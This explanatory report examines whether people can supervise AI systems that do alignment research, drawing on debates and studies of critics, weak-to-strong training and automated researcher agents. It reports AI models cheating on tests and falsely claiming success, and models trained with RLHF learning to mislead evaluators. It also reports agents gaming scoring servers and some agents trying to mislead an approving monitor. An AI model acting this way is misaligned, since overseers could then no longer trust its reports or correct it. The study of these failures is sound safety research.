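John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, objected that the post ignored the main problem. If developers train a system to write proposals that look promising to a reviewer, they also reward proposals that fool the reviewer. This is an example of Goodhart's law: once people optimise for a measure, it tends to stop tracking what they care about. Wentworth thought that where this is the main difficulty, evaluation is no easier than generation.

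Paul Christiano, who had helped to develop RLHF, replied that the answer depends on the field. He thought that people can recognise good work far more easily than they can produce it in mathematics, physics and computer science, but that the gap is small in fields where everything rests on complicated judgements. He placed alignment somewhere in the middle, with large differences between its branches. Wentworth answered that evaluation is easy in mathematics and physics because those fields have precise definitions of what they study, which alignment does not have yet. Christiano thought that good definitions are also easier to recognise than to invent.

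Another commenter illustrated the objection with hypothetical numbers. The commenter supposed that, among all texts of 10,000 bits (about 1,250 characters), 2^200 are alignment proposals that look promising to a reviewer, and 2^100 of those are correct. A system that picked a promising proposal at random would have one chance in 2^100 of picking a correct one. Longer reviews would eliminate many bad proposals, but the commenter guessed that 2^150 might still look promising after five years of study.

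Christiano replied that the same count would also be a reason to reject proposals written by people, however clever the writer. He thought it left out the most important factor, how good the reviewers are. Fooling the reviewer is easier than doing good work in a short review, but he expected doing good work to soon become easier than faking it in a long review with well-informed critics looking for holes.

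Wentworth thought that people who write a proposal can explain much of how they arrived at it, and that faking a whole train of thought is harder for them than faking a conclusion. But in his view, an AI system may think so differently from people that a fake human-looking explanation would be easier for it to produce than a true one.

One defence of the plan was that if people can't recognise a good alignment proposal more easily than they can write one, human-made proposals are in trouble too, because their authors will struggle to convince anyone to adopt them. This is a good answer to anyone who would rather leave alignment to human researchers, but it doesn't show that the automated plan would work, since both approaches could fail. Human researchers may also make honest mistakes, but unlike a model rewarded for approval, they haven't been trained over thousands of attempts to write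 whatever reviewers like best. One suggested way to avoid this problem was to train a model to imitate alignment researchers instead of rewarding it for their approval.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has worked in cryptography, thought people would be too easy to convince. He cited the history of philosophy and cryptography as evidence that informal arguments often look good but contain hidden flaws. He guessed that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, took about a tenth of the effort people had already spent learning to recognise a good cipher, for instance by discovering the attacks it must resist. Even now, nobody can prove that AES is secure. Christiano still had no doubt that recognising a good cipher, or a good attack on one, is easier than inventing one.

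Both of them can be right. Cryptographers can judge a new cipher with fairly little effort because their field has already built up the knowledge they use. Alignment is a much younger field, and the supervisors in Leike's plan would have had to acquire much of the equivalent knowledge while they were judging the research.

The disagreement continued in 2024, when Wentworth guessed in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that most of the difference between his views on AI and Christiano's came from how easy each thought it was to verify a solution.

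### Critics that learn to sound right

Wentworth's objection also applies to the AI critics meant to make reviewers better. Filan's worry about critiques that merely sound right is a version of it. He thought the training could settle into a stable pattern in which each critic finds more real flaws than the last, or one in which each writes more convincing "pseudo-critiques". Either could look like steady improvement to the people involved.

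Leike thought that experiments could measure the effect. One was the planned stress test with deliberately misaligned models, which would show how much effort it takes to get a deceptive model past the checks.

Leike's other measurement was the discriminator-critique gap, which compares the flaws a model can detect with the flaws it reports. He believed training could get a model to report the flaws it can detect, because training can adjust every weight in the network and so draw on knowledge stored anywhere in it. If a single neuron registered whether code was bad, researchers could find it using roughly as many examples as the logarithm of the number of neurons, or about 30 examples for a billion neurons. Leike said that networks do not really work like this, but the calculation suggests that the amount of data need not be an obstacle.

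Filan pointed out that the discriminator, like the critic, might learn to detect what seems like a problem to people rather than what is one. Leike answered that an AI system could plant the flaws and explain why each altered version is worse, since a person can check that explanation fairly easily. Filan saw some hope in this, because an AI that can make bad work look good may be less able to make good work look bad. Leike agreed that he should not have called the result "ground truth", but he thought researchers could still become very confident in it.

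This is a good answer for flaws that people can recognise once someone explains them, but a much weaker one for flaws that competent people would still disagree about after hearing the explanation.

### How honest research could add up to a false assurance

Four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, have since developed this problem into a detailed argument against relying on automated alignment research. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that people could end up confident that a dangerous model is safe even if the AI systems doing the research are not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal).

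The argument starts from the overall safety assessment that developers need before they hand over to the next model. This is a judgement, based on all the evidence, of how likely that model is to be safe. Bowkis and colleagues define it as an estimate of the probability that the model is not scheming. The estimate has to be calibrated, so if developers assign a 1% risk of scheming to each of many models, about one in 100 of them should turn out to be scheming. If the next model will also do alignment research, the assessment must cover whether people will be able to judge its work well enough to assess the model after that.

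Reaching such an estimate involves many fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria of success and on which competent experts may disagree. People do some fuzzy tasks reliably, such as judging whether a picture shows a bus, even though nobody can specify exactly what makes it show one. The difficulty comes from fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Alignment research has many of these because developers can't safely give a powerful model a real chance to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does. They have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and decide how far the results apply to the model they care about.

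Training then makes the remaining errors harder to find. Suppose a system makes coding mistakes and unjustified inferences equally often, and reviewers catch 90% of the coding mistakes but only 10% of the unjustified inferences. If training penalises the errors they catch, it will discourage coding mistakes much more strongly than unjustified inferences. After training, the system's papers may contain fewer errors, but most of those left will be the kind reviewers miss. Reviewers will find few errors and may conclude that the research is better than it is.

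AI systems may also make mistakes that no human colleague would, so reviewers don't think to look for them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI doing research that names a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. Reviewers with a large volume of papers are under pressure to read quickly. Eventually the research may depend on arguments that no person can follow.

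Current systems already misreport their work on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. People can still catch many of these errors easily, but the argument is about what happens when the tasks become harder to check.

### Two results with one hidden assumption

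Even if every paper is correct, people can still combine their results wrongly. Suppose supervisors think there is a 20% chance that the next model is misaligned, and then receive two reassuring results. First, the model answered trick questions honestly. Second, an interpretability tool that detects lying found no sign of it while the model answered similar questions. A safe model would always pass both tests, and a misaligned model would pass each 10% of the time.

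If the tests are independent, a misaligned model would pass both only 1% of the time. If a model does pass both, the supervisors should lower their estimate of the chance that it is misaligned from 20% to about 0.25%.

But both tests assume that the model doesn't know it is being tested. If a misaligned model recognises the questions as a test, it can answer honestly, leaving no lie for the tool to detect. Suppose a misaligned model passes either test only in this way. It will then pass both whenever it passes one, which is 10% of the time, so the second result adds nothing, even though neither result was wrong. The correct probability that the model is misaligned is about 2.4%, or one in 41, which is nearly ten times as high as the supervisors think.

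The error grows with the number of results. If supervisors treated ten such results as independent, they would put the risk at about one in 40 billion, when the correct figure would still be one in 41. Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar case, in which ten papers all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave.

The general rule is simple. Let q be the probability that a misaligned model gets past every test because a shared assumption is false. Otherwise, let it get past each test independently with probability e. Its chance of passing all n tests is

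q + (1 − q) × eⁿ

More tests reduce the second term but don't change q. An automated researcher that produces thousands of papers can therefore make the evidence look overwhelming without making it much stronger. Supervisors have to work out which assumptions the papers share and how likely those assumptions are to be false. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to share more hidden assumptions than human research, because copies of one model have the same weights and training data.

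Leike's premise helps little here. Reading a paper may be much easier than writing it, but checking an overall safety assessment means weighing most of the same evidence again. A supervisor who accepts the assessment without weighing that evidence is trusting whoever produced it. Asking an AI system to pick the few most important papers would reduce the reading, but the supervisor would then have to trust the system's choice.

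Researchers in scalable oversight usually respond by breaking the assessment into smaller questions. Bowkis and colleagues see two obstacles to this. First, some of the smaller questions are still fuzzy, such as how relevant an experiment on one deliberately misaligned model is to a different model. Second, the answers are probabilities that depend on one another, and existing methods can't recombine them satisfactorily. Another approach is to train a system on easier tasks and hope that its skill carries over to harder ones, but people would need to judge the harder tasks to find out whether it had.

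The argument is theoretical and includes no estimate of how often such failures would occur. Human researchers also share assumptions and write to win reviewers' approval. Scientists have often corrected the resulting errors because later experiments exposed them, as happened with the aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment research can rely on this, since developers might discover their error only after deploying a misaligned model.

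### Which alignment research people can evaluate

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, was more hopeful in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025). He agreed that evaluation was a serious obstacle but thought it would affect some parts of the field much more than others.

Some alignment research aims to improve a number, such as how often a model cheats on its tests, and people can see whether it has improved. Much of the rest resembles ordinary experimental science, in which researchers have to judge whether an experiment was well designed, what its result means and what it predicts. People have a good record of settling such questions in physics and biology, where they can run more experiments or check the mathematics. Carlsmith expected most empirical alignment research to be about as easy to evaluate as work in those sciences.

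Carlsmith was more worried about conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. His main examples are philosophy and forecasts of the distant future, where experts persistently disagree. In alignment, conceptual work includes identifying new threats, choosing an overall strategy and arguing that a system is safe. He also counted the 2018 paper in which Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling as conceptual work, so the training method behind OpenAI's plan began as an idea that researchers could not yet test.

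Carlsmith proposed automating the empirical work first. Developers could then use that work to test critics, improve interpretability and study how training generalizes, which would help them judge conceptual work. He was cautiously optimistic that the first automated researcher would not require a major conceptual advance. He also noted that companies have a commercial reason to develop better evaluation because they need it for other kinds of AI work, though it might arrive too late for alignment.

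Carlsmith's optimism depends on separating empirical work from conceptual work, and Bowkis and colleagues question whether that is possible. An AI system that searches a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to construct the test and how to interpret an ambiguous response. These choices affect what the results mean, even when the work looks like routine empirical research. Carlsmith can reply that biologists make such choices all the time. The disagreement is then about whether further experiments will expose a bad choice before anyone relies on it. They often can when the models are weak enough to study safely. Whether the findings also hold for a much more capable model is partly a conceptual question, and Carlsmith accepted that any safety case would include some conceptual work.

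People can also evaluate the process that produced a piece of work. A reader who cannot follow a textbook on string theory may still trust it because of who wrote it. Researchers usually have good evidence that their colleagues are trying to do good research, but Carlsmith thought such evidence might be harder to get for AI systems. Supervisors would therefore have to study the system itself as well as its papers.

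### What the supervisors would need to know

If Leike was right about evaluation and most of the work was empirical, competence in machine learning, the skill OpenAI was hiring for, would cover much of what supervisors needed. They could judge experiments as they judged their colleagues', with critics to help them. But Leike's example of judging a paper assumes a qualified reader. Wentworth remarked in another exchange that people who successfully delegate intellectual work could often have done it themselves, and gave reading an academic paper as an example.

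In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), Wentworth argues that the client's ignorance is usually the main limit on delegating intellectual work. An expert may hand over something that only looks right, or the two may wrongly believe they understand each other. Even a well-meaning expert may have to guess what a confused client wants. Wentworth therefore thinks a few people who understood alignment deeply would be worth more than a large team of good engineers. Christiano agreed at least that people who had become very good at alignment were more likely to know what to look for, and gave this as a reason to keep working on it directly.

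*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025) proposes training AI systems to improve their beliefs as well as the best human researchers can, and to report what they find faithfully. If this works, supervisors would not need correct views about alignment at the start. They would still need to recognise good research practice, which is less demanding but not trivial.

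The argument of Bowkis and colleagues suggests that supervisors need skill in weighing a body of evidence. A supervisor would have to notice that two reassuring results depend on the same assumption, estimate how likely it is to be false, and ask for an experiment that does not depend on it. Good engineers and alignment theorists may lack this skill. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing from forecasters and from engineers who write safety cases, since both have to combine judgements that are not independent. Some safety engineers use networks of probabilities to map how one piece of evidence depends on another.

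They also suggest selecting and training the judges, but doubt that better human judgement will be enough on its own. In one experiment they propose, one team has an AI system hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team tries to find them with AI assistance. A developer could use this to learn which errors its supervisors tend to miss before it has to depend on them.

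## Experiments on people and weak models supervising stronger ones

Some OpenAI researchers ran a simpler test of this kind a year before the company announced the superalignment plan. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) had people hide flaws in summaries and counted how often other people found them, with and without a critic. Leike was a coauthor, and the 50% improvement he mentioned to Wiblin matches the study's main result.

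### People looking for flaws with a critic's help

The judges were paid annotators. They each read a summary of one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story, and listed every flaw they could find, with no time limit. In half the cases, the annotator also saw up to eight criticisms from a model and could adopt any of them with a click.

The people who wrote the misleading summaries recorded the flaws they had hidden. Annotators found the hidden flaw 27% of the time when working alone and 45% of the time with the critic. The critic hardly changed how long they took. It did not make them noticeably less accurate either, since the writers accepted 73% of the criticisms from annotators working alone and 71% from those with the critic.

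A second annotator would have helped about as much as the critic. If two unassisted annotators missed flaws independently, at least one of them would find the hidden flaw 47% of the time. So a critic might let 100 supervisors check work as well as 200 could without one. That gain is small compared with the output of a system that does the work of 100,000 people.

Both detection rates are also below the 50% assumed in the workload estimate. If supervisors read a random 2% of the work and notice 27% of the flaws in it, their chance of finding at least one of 300 independent flaws is 80%, down from 95% at the assumed rate. With the critic's help, the chance is 93%.

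Saunders and colleagues pointed out that summaries are not very hard for people to judge, so the result might not hold on harder tasks. The model had also learned from criticisms written by the same pool of annotators, so it may mostly have reminded people of things they would have noticed on a more careful reading. That is useful, but it does not show that a critic can help with flaws nobody in the pool would recognise.

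OpenAI's next study used a harder task and more skilled judges. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested a critic called CriticGPT on Python code from ChatGPT. The human reviewers were contractors who reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and look things up, and they typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. To create known bugs, other contractors inserted subtle errors into the code and described them in writing. These contractors tried to choose bugs that a critic would miss at least once in three attempts.

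CriticGPT still caught many more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues also used code with natural errors that a person had already caught. For that code, contractors who compared reviews without knowing who wrote them preferred CriticGPT's review to the human one in 63% of cases.

McAleese and colleagues read some of the human reviews to find out why they were worse. The main reason was that people made fewer comments. The second was that they sometimes lacked specific knowledge, such as of a particular Python library, and the third was that some bugs were hard to spot. General experience was therefore not enough for this work. McAleese and colleagues were sure that some people could beat the critic, but these reviewers were typical of the contractors OpenAI relied on to train ChatGPT.

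People raised fewer false alarms than the critic, which often reported bugs that did not exist. Longer reviews identified more real bugs but also contained more false alarms. When contractors edited the critic's review, they contributed mainly by deleting false claims and less often added bugs that the critic had missed. The edited reviews were more thorough than those of contractors working alone. They had fewer false alarms than the critic's own reviews but were no more thorough.

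The critic also found errors that contractors had missed. OpenAI ran it on answers from ChatGPT's training data that one contractor had rated "flawless", most of which had nothing to do with code. When the critic reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating to only 6% of the "flawless" answers. This comparison combines two benefits of the critic, which selected the answers for people to review again and pointed out possible problems in them.

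All of the code was fairly short, and none of it required reading several files together. The study also did not test whether a model trained on the better reviews would write better code. McAleese and colleagues assumed that it would, but noted that a critic can add its own consistent biases to people's judgements.

### Flaws a model detects but does not report

Saunders and colleagues also measured the discriminator-critique gap, but without the planted flaws that Leike later described to Filan. A model writes two answers to the same question. As a discriminator, it picks the one it considers less likely to be flawed. As a critic, it criticises both answers, and a person decides which criticisms are valid and how serious they are. The critic's pick is the answer with the less serious flaws. If people rated the discriminator's picks 5.4 out of 7 on average and the critic's picks 5.2, the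 gap would be 0.2 points, which would suggest that the model could detect differences in quality that its criticisms did not convey.

For summaries, the models detected more flaws than they reported, and this gap was about as large for big models as for small ones. Results varied in artificial tasks with exact answers. The models detected more than they reported in a logic puzzle, but their criticisms did better than the discriminator in addition and in a reading test. Making models more capable did not reliably close the gap.

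These measurements can mislead in either direction. A discriminator might mark an answer down because it recognises a careless writer's style, without having noticed any particular flaw. The critic then has no flaw to report, but the gap makes it look as if it is withholding one. The critic can also guess at a flaw and let the person check whether the guess is right. Lucky guesses can make the gap small even if the model leaves out flaws it has detected. The safest conclusion for supervisors is that when a critic reports no flaws, this is weak evidence that it has detected none.

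### Training models to write solutions people can check

Making the work itself easier to judge can also reduce the demands on supervisors. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI on school mathematics problems. They first trained a model only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually made little sense. Seventy-five contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct, and they were slower and less accurate on solutions from later in the model's training.

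Kirchner and colleagues then added a verifier, a much smaller model that learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The large model earns rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong ones in its sneaky role. After each round, a new verifier trains on examples from both roles, so the verifiers gradually get better at catching sneaky solutions. In one late example, the sneaky model divides 1,150 by 400, gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, and concludes that a painting job needs four gallons of paint rather than three.

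After several rounds, people could judge the model's helpful solutions about as well as those it wrote before training, and far more of the helpful solutions were correct. The model still got fewer answers right than the one trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. Leike had told Filan that he would accept a less capable automated researcher if it was easier to trust, and this experiment is an example of that trade-off.

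The training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the large model's computing power. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, the training became unstable and the large model wrote poor solutions that were hard to follow. The training also failed when the two models were the same size, possibly because the large model could then predict the verifier's mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better training settings would have solved both problems. If the pattern is real, clearer writing could make up for only some of a judge's lack of skill.

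The method also needs the correct answer to every training problem, because the sneaky and helpful models would otherwise earn the same reward for the same convincing solution. Correct answers were easy to get for school mathematics, but they would be much harder to get for new research.

### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when the reward depends on human judgement instead of a known answer. They trained one small language model to answer questions about a long passage and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They did not tell either model to mislead anyone.

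Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run and test. Neither group had AI assistance. The table shows the share of wrong outputs that the evaluators accepted as correct.

| Task and source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
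|---|---|---|
| Questions; a model of people's judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions; a model of the public's preferences between chatbot answers | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs; passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues set the reward for programs using a substitute for human judgement. They chose this substitute because their evaluators usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

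RLHF made people approve of the models' output more often but barely made it more correct. In the first row, the student evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. It rose even though they spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them.

The trained model's programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that the students looked for first. One program passed all the tests that evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. An earlier program for the same problem had passed 58.3% of the full set but had an error that was easy to find. The model that answered questions became better at inventing evidence and keeping a false argument consistent.

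Bowkis and colleagues later predicted a similar effect in automated research, where training would remove the errors that reviewers catch and leave the ones they miss. A supervisor who catches 70% of a model's faulty programs today may catch only about 50% after the model has trained on judgements like theirs. OpenAI would therefore have had to repeat any test of its supervisors' competence as training went on, using new errors from the current model.

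When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for answers that were actually correct, the remaining errors misled people far less often. Their evaluators had little time and no critic to help them, and the study did not compare more and less skilled people. A patient expert with good tools might have been much harder to mislead.

OpenAI planned to test its validation methods on deliberately misaligned models. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. In earlier research, such a detector had been almost perfect at catching a model trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared. It did little better than chance on the programs in this study, where nobody had planned the deception. They tested only one method on a small model, but the result shows that a detector can pass a test on deliberately misaligned models and still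 miss problems that ordinary training produces.

### A small model in place of the human supervisor

In OpenAI's best-known experiment from the superalignment period, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the strong model performs better than the supervisor whose labels it trained on. If a strong model can learn what a weak supervisor means without copying the supervisor's mistakes, people might be able to supervise systems whose work they cannot fully judge.

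The researchers first train a small model on correct answers and use it to label new examples, including the ones it gets wrong. They then train a large model on those labels. For comparison, they train another copy of the large model on correct labels, which shows roughly what it can do with perfect supervision. The main measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (strong model with weak labels − weak supervisor) / (strong model with correct labels − weak supervisor)

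Suppose the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, and the strong model reaches 70% with the supervisor's labels and 80% with correct ones. Its PGR is then (70 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 50%. A PGR of zero means the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 100% means it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

On 22 standard language tasks, a model from the GPT-4 family typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was roughly as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. Burns and colleagues raised this to nearly 80% by also rewarding the large model for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels. In the example above, this would raise accuracy from 70% to 76%.

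The results were much worse when the models had to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer. This task is part of ordinary RLHF, and it resembles a supervisor's work more closely than the language tasks do. The strong model usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, so it would reach 62% in the example. Extra training on the text of the conversations helped, and combining it with stopping training at the ideal moment raised the PGR to between 30% and 40%. But the researchers could find that moment only by checking against the correct answers.

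Burns and colleagues also tried bootstrapping, in which each model supervises a slightly stronger one, as in OpenAI's plan for handing research from one system to the next. This clearly helped with chess puzzles, but in early experiments it made only a small difference on the language tasks and no difference in predicting people's preferences.

The study therefore tests whether less human skill could be enough, but it does not measure how much skill any person has. Its results suggest that the supervisor's ability still matters. On the language tasks, better supervisors left a smaller gap to close, and their students recovered a larger share of it. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a theoretical paper from 2025, supports this by deriving limits on the strong model's errors that depend mainly on the weak model and the training objective. The weak model has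 to do well on new examples, and its confidence has to match how often it is right. If this carries over to people, good supervisors have to know when they are unsure.

Burns and colleagues listed two reasons why their results might be too optimistic. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so they may copy human mistakes more readily than these models copied the mistakes of a smaller one. The large models had also been trained on a great deal of human writing about tasks like these, but no such writing would exist for superhuman work. As one check, they suggested having eight- or nine-year-old children supervise a current model.

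PGR is also hard to use in practice, because calculating it requires the correct answers, both to score the models and to train the strong one for comparison. Supervisors of an automated alignment researcher would not have these answers for the questions they cared about most. They could measure PGR on easier questions, but the result might not carry over, since PGR was 80% on some tasks and 10% on another.

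### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Later research has looked more closely at why AI help can fail. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people checking an AI system that they know is usually right. In the second, participants searched the web to verify long answers from a 2023 version of GPT-4. One group also received step-by-step research guidance from the same model. The paper concludes that it is not easy to give people checking such a system meaningful help.

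For example, if an AI system is right 90% of the time, a judge who accepts every answer will also be right 90% of the time but catch no errors. A judge who looks mainly for evidence that the system is right will usually find some. Guidance from the same system might make this worse by directing the judge to sources that agree with it. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of supervisors, because it can be high even when they never catch the errors that matter. OpenAI would have needed to measure separately how many wrong answers each supervisor accepted, as Wen and colleagues did.

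*Tampered ML* (2026) tests something closer to judging research, although its judges are AI models rather than people. Each model compares two proposals for a machine learning experiment that are identical except for a flaw deliberately added to one of them. Leading models from 2026 still miss many of these flaws, and their choice also depends on which proposal comes first. They favour proposals that are specific, describe their procedure openly and follow common practice, even when the flaw lies in one of those features.

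Human reviewers may well share these preferences, since detailed, conventional proposals usually are better. The comparison was also easier than a real review, where reviewers have no correct version to compare with and several weaknesses may interact. *Tampered ML* adds that researchers can settle some design choices only by running both experiments. The critics are now very capable at other tasks but still unreliable at deciding whether an experiment can support its conclusion, which is a problem for any plan that uses critics to make up for a shortage of expert judges.

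### How far these tasks are from judging alignment research

The longest reviews in these experiments took people about 50 minutes, and the shortest judgements took less than a minute. Someone supervising alignment research would have to follow a line of work for weeks or months and remember what earlier results assumed. The experiments on single answers and short programs did not test this ability.

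The experiments also needed questions whose answers someone already knew. Either researchers had hidden the flaw themselves, or they could run a full set of tests, or several people had worked out the answer without time pressure. Known answers let researchers calculate that annotators missed 73% of hidden flaws, but restricted the experiments to questions people could already settle.

Most of the judges were paid annotators, freelancers or students. Alignment researchers would probably do better in their own field, especially since one of the code reviewers' main weaknesses was a lack of specific knowledge. But they would also face much harder material, written by a system that may have been trained on judgements like theirs. The detection rates from these studies therefore do not show how many flaws alignment researchers would catch.

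In a study by Saunders and colleagues, two annotators agreed only about 75% of the time on which of two summaries was better, or which of two criticisms was more helpful. Collecting more opinions can reduce random mistakes, but not mistakes that most of the judges share. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes a method for tasks that no single expert can judge. It combines weaker human judgements to estimate how well an AI system performs without a full set of correct answers. Most existing methods of scalable oversight assume that one person can judge each small part of a task clearly and correctly. Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often this assumption fails in alignment research.

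## What automated research has required of its supervisors

By 2026, AI agents could work for days at a time on research problems, including alignment problems. People still chose the problems, built the tests and decided what the results were worth. How much time and expertise this took depended largely on whether a computer could score the results.

### Problems that a computer can score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic had AI agents work on the problem behind OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments, which is how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. Jiaxin Wen, the lead author, also led the 2024 study of wrong answers that become more convincing after RLHF. Leike, who had moved to Anthropic, was a coauthor.

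Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 proposed methods, tested them and shared their findings. In five days, for about $18,000, they recovered 97% of the performance gap on a dataset of preferences between chatbot answers. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the same problem and recovered 23%. The agents' figure is probably too high. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents could submit unlimited attempts and keep those that scored well, which in effect made the test data part of the tuning.

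A server held the correct answers and scored each attempt, so nobody had to judge the methods one by one. The researchers did much of their work beforehand, choosing the data and removing patterns that would let a model guess the answers. In the coding problems, for instance, they balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty so that a model could not use difficulty to guess which programs were correct. They also gave each agent a different, loosely worded research direction, because agents without one soon converged on a few approaches. The directions helped the agents improve faster and end with better results. More detailed guidance did not help, and in early trials the agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed workflow.

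Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that choosing research directions was the only meaningful role people had played in this research. His account leaves out the work of finding out how the agents got their scores. Some agents submitted the same predictions twice with one answer changed, and learned the correct answer from whichever version scored higher. Others were meant to judge programs with the help of the weaker model's labels, but ran the programs instead. A supervisor who read only the scores would have counted these tricks as successes. None of the researchers had predicted them, and when the researchers closed one loophole, the agents found others.

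The researchers also had to find out whether the methods worked elsewhere. They tried two on new mathematics and coding data. One worked on both, and the other failed on code. When they tried one of the best methods in Anthropic's production training, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspected they had applied it badly, so even interpreting the failure took further expert work.

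Wen and colleagues report that they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent inventing them, although they do not say how many hours they spent. This supports Leike's claim that judging alignment research is easier than doing it, at least for methods that are given a score. The team expects this to change if developers reward agents only for results, because the agents may then produce ideas that work but are hard for people to verify.

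### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used the same approach to make models safer. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs (sycophancy), and obeying harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak. For each, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for a training method to reduce it in a small model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

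Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score a method had closed:

closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

If a model scores 40% before training and 70% afterwards, the method has closed half of the distance to 100%. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the share closed on each benchmark, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closes 50%, 50% and 2% on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 34% but a geometric mean of 17%. A method that fails to improve any one benchmark scores zero. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one safety benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents.

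The agents' top-scoring method improved scores on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They reduced bad behaviour in almost all tests with Petri, an automated audit in which an AI system tries to provoke misbehaviour in conversation.

For comparison, 28 researchers wrote 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and earned $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

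The comparison favours the agents because they could try something, see the score and adjust, while the researchers had to submit their ideas without testing them. The agents also had roughly 150 scored methods per failure to choose from, compared with about four for the researchers, and the best of 150 noisy scores usually overstates how good the method is. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both preserved the model's general abilities and scored above zero, which shows how often reasonable ideas fail when nobody can revise them. Chen and colleagues treat the results as evidence for a division of labour rather than as a direct comparison. People would choose or build the benchmarks, agents would search for methods, and people would refine what the agents find.

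In a second comparison, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and 30 without one. The results were similar, which seems to conflict with the benefit that Wen and colleagues found from assigning directions. But Wen and colleagues used loose directions to spread the agents out, whereas each of Chen and colleagues' guided runs began from one specific idea. Their agents also started by reading a survey of published research, so even the unguided runs drew on human ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on one published approach. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey from a run on sycophancy, the agents closed about 21% of the distance instead of 29%, though this was a single trial.

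People could not have inspected all the work. At two hours each, reviewing the agents' 1,601 methods would have taken one person more than a year and a half of full-time work. Instead, an AI monitor checked each program before it ran, and another scanned the logs afterwards. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 cases, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had rerun the same method to get a higher score by chance, but eight had tried to mislead the monitor that approved their plans. The count includes only the cases the monitors caught. Claude Opus 4.8 made the final decision on suspected cheating and also powered the agents, so the judge and the agents could have had the same blind spots.

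Another experiment resembles the handover in Leike's plan. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures, close to the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. However, the early version had already received some alignment training. The audit also covered only the ten failures, so a supervisor deciding whether to trust the new model would need to look for other problems too.

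### Why measurable targets need fewer expert judgements

A benchmark lets people make a judgement once and apply it to every method. Experts decide what counts as deception and write or choose the test cases, and a computer can then score 1,601 methods without asking them again. For this reason, Chen and colleagues consider their task comparatively safe to automate. They distinguish it from the hard-to-supervise research that Bowkis and colleagues describe, where errors go undetected because human judgement is flawed.

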